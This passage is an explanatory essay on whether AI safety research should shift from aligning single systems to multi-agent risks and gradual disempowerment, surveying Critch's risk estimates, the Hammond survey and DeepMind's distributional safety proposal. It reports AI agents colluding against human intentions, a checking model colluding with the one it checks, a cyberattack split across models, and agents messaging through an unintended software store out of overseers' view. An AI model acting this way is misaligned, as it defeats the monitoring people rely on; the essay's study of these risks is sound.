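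Partial success could even make things worse. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, calls this the "ditch of danger". Nobody gains much by deploying a badly misaligned system, but a better-aligned one is useful enough to tempt its owner to deploy it before anyone can trust it. Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars, with a one in a million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths, but the owner's risk of dying is only one in a million. *Summary of AI research considerations for human existential safety* describes a related worry from a 2020 report by Critch and Krueger, that solving the problems of one person with one AI system could hasten the arrival of many interacting systems before anyone had prepared for them.

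The same objection applies to research on groups. Critch scored ten research areas for how much they might help prevent extinction, and gave a low score to multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems to interact. He expected companies to use it mostly to run fleets of fast machines, which might learn to cooperate with each other and leave people out. The table shows six of his scores, which he calls entirely subjective.

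| Research area | Simplest case it applies to | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how a model reaches its answers) | One person, one AI system | 8 |
| Accountability | Many people, many AI systems | 8 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | Many people, one AI system | 7 |
| Fairness | Many people, one AI system | 6 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Many AI systems, no people | 2 |
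| Preference learning (inferring what a person wants) | One person, one AI system | 1 |

Interpretability shares the top score, although Critch classifies it under single systems, so his advice was not simply to study groups of agents instead of individual ones. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, he adds that any technical field could fail to help humanity, depending on how people apply it.

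His forecasts have also changed. In 2021 he put the chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century, until humanity died out, at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI system at about 3% at most. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, Critch (2024) put the chance of extinction after losing control of one of the first very capable systems at 35%, with a further 50% for a gradual surrender of control afterwards. The categories are not quite the same, but the ratio of gradual to sudden danger fell from at least three to less than one and a half. These are one person's estimates, and anyone who shared them would still have a strong reason to work on single systems, because the 35% risk mostly comes first.

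Critch focuses on the later danger partly because he thinks others now take the earlier one seriously. He also thinks that obedient AI would not help if its owners were content for machines to replace humanity. He guesses, from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, that 1 to 10% of AI developers feel this way. He responded by starting a health technology company, in the hope that industries that serve people will keep some economic power in human hands. One reader fairly objected that the post doesn't make a full case for this plan.

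### What research on groups involves

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), organised by the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the most thorough survey of the subject. It distinguishes three kinds of failure. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as the sellers in pricing experiments did.

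Miscoordination is the clearest case of a group failing without a misaligned member. Suppose two driverless cars meet head-on and each wants only to avoid a crash. If each swerves to its left or right at random, they collide half the time. A rule about which side to take would help, but making the cars care more about safety would not. Hammond and colleagues point out that even capable, aligned agents with nearly identical aims can produce arbitrarily bad outcomes, though this doesn't establish how often they do.

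A group can also do something dangerous that none of its members would do alone. Someone could divide a cyberattack into steps that each look harmless and give them to different models, all of which had passed safety tests. Stopping one model would stop the attack only if no other model could take over its step.

People who study only single systems also need some of the research on groups. Developers increasingly use one AI system to check another, and the check fails if the two collude. Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of how well such arrangements withstand collusion. They also accept that nobody has solved the simpler problem of making one system safe, and that some group dangers, such as a group acquiring a goal that none of its members has, are hard to test even in toy settings.

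Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a more concrete programme in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They consider the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will first appear as a network of specialised agents. They suggest having agents trade in controlled markets with four layers of protection: the rules of the market, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Every agent would have an identity tied to its legal owner. An agent that filled a shared database with repetitive material would pay a fee. Sudden surges of activity would trigger a slowdown or a halt, and monitors would look for clusters of agents that were starting to work as a single, more capable unit.

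An agent would deposit a bond before taking on a high-stakes task, and would lose the bond if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Like the penalty in the two-firm example, the bond has to be larger if the overseer misses more cases, and it deters only an agent that cares about the money. Some of the agents at OpenAI gave up their own chances of success to help the group, and might have given up a bond too.

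Tomašev and colleagues think a group may be easier to govern than one very powerful system, because overseers can regulate transactions between agents more easily than reasoning inside a model. That holds only for transactions the overseers know about. For example, OpenAI's agents communicated through a software store that nobody had intended for messages. The layers of oversight would also protect less if the overseer ran on the same model as the agents, since copies of one model tend to fail together.

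The programme does not replace work on single systems. Its second layer requires every agent in the market to be individually aligned, and many of the other measures are not yet usable.

### Could aligned AI do the rest?

Christiano disputes that competition would push aligned companies into disaster, and he thinks aligning each system with its user (intent alignment) is the easiest way to make progress. Shulman expects that even reasonably good methods, enough to stop AI systems from lying to their users or killing them, would remove most of the risk. Shah would also have one more technical researcher work on intent alignment rather than on groups of systems, other things being equal, but he thinks it matters more which topic the researcher finds more interesting. That is probably good advice for an individual, but a funder still has to choose between the two topics.

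Kosoy gives a reason to leave work on cooperation until later. If researchers solve alignment, people can ask their aligned systems to design cooperative AI, even if those systems are not good at cooperating themselves. The systems would also have an incentive to become cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same.

The example of the two firms shows what this second step requires. Suppose one firm's AI system keeps its safety check only when it can see that the other firm's system will do the same. Two such systems earn 3 each instead of 2. Against a firm that always drops its check, the system drops its own and still earns 2, so the firm loses nothing by adopting it and may gain. However, a rival could pretend to have such a system and then drop its check, leaving the honest firm with 1. The honest firm gains 1 from meeting a genuine partner and loses 1 from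 meeting a convincing fake, so it benefits on average only if genuine partners are more likely than fakes.

Kosoy's argument relies on one system being able to verify another. Kosoy called the conclusion plausible but wanted more research on it. Shulman agreed that capable aligned systems could do the technical work on cooperation, but added that the more important coordination problems arise earlier, among the people developing AI. Shulman's view counts against putting much effort now into training agents to cooperate, and in favour of working on agreements between laboratories and between governments.

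Delegation could also go wrong even if every AI is loyal. Another participant imagined countries handing military decisions to AI advisers that are loyal but bad at bargaining. The advisers sincerely recommend threats that will be carried out automatically, their leaders agree, and an incident triggers the threats. Shulman doubted that leaders would irrevocably hand such decisions to incompetent systems, and expected a powerful AI to foresee the danger. The participant replied that leaders might see an AI do well in other fields and wrongly assume it was good at bargaining too. Checking this would take tests that researchers on cooperation would have to develop. The need for such tests seems the best answer to the case for waiting, because people need to know whether an AI can handle negotiations before they let it conduct them.

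### An AI that extends its user

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has argued that people could gradually lose their influence even if every current technical plan for alignment succeeded. One alignment researcher replied that *corrigible* AI would prevent this. The word usually describes a system that accepts correction, but this researcher used it in a stronger sense, for a system that works as a part of its user. The researcher compared this to gaining prosthetic legs rather than being carried in a sedan chair, and accepted that corrigibility in this sense is still a concept and far from a technical plan.

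Such an AI would help the board that no longer understands what its company is doing, but it would do less for the accountant whose employer has acquired the prosthetic legs. Kulveit (2025) makes this point about aligned AI in general in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. The most capable systems will probably belong to companies or governments, which weaker AI will already have changed. For a system to faithfully serve each individual, someone would first have to shift a lot of power towards individuals.

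David Duvenaud, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered the researcher differently. He said that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve collective action problems like the one the two firms face. He was unsure, and said it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

### Does getting smarter help?

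Much of the disagreement depends on Duvenaud's question of whether greater intelligence makes cooperation easier or harder. If it makes cooperation easier, researchers can concentrate on alignment and leave much of the rest to aligned systems. If it makes cooperation harder, alignment alone could leave people in a worse arms race, even with AI advisers that serve them faithfully.

Duvenaud imagined several states in such a race, each with a very capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might also compete to be the first to make an irreversible threat, or the weaker ones might reject a complicated deal for fear of losing power under it later. In a second example, monkeys have honest human representatives but still lose their forest, because other humans create more wealth and outbid them for the land. This example is mainly about unequal power. It shows how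 loyal representatives can fail their clients, but it is less useful for judging whether cleverer representatives would fail more often.

Intelligence alone doesn't change the incentives of the two firms. Each gains 1 by dropping its check, and a smarter firm would only see this more clearly. But how often a regulator catches them could change. If the penalty is 1.5 and the regulator catches 60% of violations, the expected penalty is 0.9, so a firm still gains by dropping its check. At 80%, the expected penalty is 1.2, which is more than the firm gains. Better AI would help the regulator detect violations and help the firms hide them, so whether the agreement held would depend on which improved more.

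The answer may therefore differ by problem. Better AI probably makes it easier to count missile silos in satellite images, but it may make it harder to confirm what goals a rival has trained its model to pursue. People have avoided nuclear war for eighty years but have been slow to limit climate change, though their intelligence was much the same in both cases. Factors other than intelligence evidently matter too, such as whether leaders expect to suffer the consequences themselves.

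Experiments could help show whether more capable AI agents cooperate better. Researchers could have AI agents represent clients whose interests partly conflict, using a weak model for every agent and then a strong one, with the same payoffs. They would measure how much of the possible joint benefit the agents secured, and how many agreements survived when each agent could break them secretly. If stronger models did better across many kinds of problem, the case for leaving cooperation to aligned AI would be much stronger. Every agent would need the stronger model, because a side that had it alone might just get a better deal for itself.

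Existing studies don't settle whether alignment research should turn from single systems to groups. The model that lost the most safety in a team on the sepsis task lost the least on the news task. The agents in those teams also shared a client, so we can learn little from the results about bargaining between rivals. Real negotiations between AI companies would be more relevant, but a failure to agree on the pace of development would still be weak evidence, since competition law might explain it just as well as any limit on intelligence.

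### Passing the problem to another field

Kulveit has noticed that people often respond to gradual disempowerment by relying on a part of society other than the one under discussion. When they hear that people may lose their economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute income. When they hear that the state may become less responsive, they point to culture and democratic institutions, and when the concern is culture, they hope for an economic or political solution. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all of these systems would need people less at the same time. Alignment researchers similarly answer that aligned AI will solve the problem later, and that if AI isn't aligned, everyone is doomed anyway.

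Kulveit suspects incentives play a part. AI companies made their plans around technical risks, careers and grants follow established topics, and probably fewer than ten economists take the problem seriously. One technical researcher who commented on the post admitted to an impulse to dismiss it because they had many ideas about alignment and none about gradual disempowerment. They still planned to stay in alignment, where the work was going well, but thought others should consider moving.

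Kulveit calls the post a subjective account, and it can't show that the people who change the subject are wrong. Researchers who have built their reputations on gradual disempowerment have incentives too. Davidson also responded to the argument by considering the economy, culture and the state together, so at least one critic did not change the subject.

### Results, money and people

By late 2026, work on single systems had produced methods that companies use. Better training has made Claude misbehave less, and better instructions and software sharply reduced attacks by OpenAI's agents in preliminary tests. Claude Opus 5.5's refusal to copy cheats suggests that a well-trained system can also protect a group. But retraining has sometimes hidden faults instead of removing them, and the attack on Hugging Face happened despite years of this research.

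Work on groups has mostly produced classifications, proposals and measurements of what goes wrong. Some remedies, such as appointing a safety lead, have helped teams of agents on particular tasks, but nobody has shown that the kind of large market Tomašev and colleagues propose would be safe. The field is younger and has had less money than research on single systems, so its fewer results don't show that it would achieve less with equal support.

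Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million in new funding for the subject in June, together with the Cooperative AI Foundation and other funders. Grants are worth up to $300,000 or $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. The call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, cites Hammond and colleagues for the claim that work on individual models is insufficient. Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026) lists the paper by Tomašev and colleagues first among those that inspired the call. Since the funders also employed or organised the researchers, the funding is a sign of serious interest more than independent support for the argument.

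The two kinds of research compete for some of the same grants, and for engineers with access to the most capable models. They compete less for researchers, because skills don't transfer easily between them. An economist who studies bargaining can't easily switch to studying the inside of a neural network, and may be more useful working on groups. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's post, one participant made a similar point about skills, but thought that research on sudden AI takeovers was still short of money and that gradual disempowerment had fewer projects ready to start.

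Another participant doubted that early work could achieve much, arguing that a small group that foresaw in 1990 the democratic backsliding of about 2020 would probably not have prevented it. This is a good objection to publishing another general warning, but a weaker one to developing a specific method, such as a safe way for rival companies to test their agents together, because officials could use the method when they needed it.

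Some projects help with both single systems and groups. If a company promises that its AI will keep an agreement, its rivals need a way to check what the model was trained to do and whether it might behave differently later. The company's own safety team needs to know the same things before giving the model access to the company's computers.
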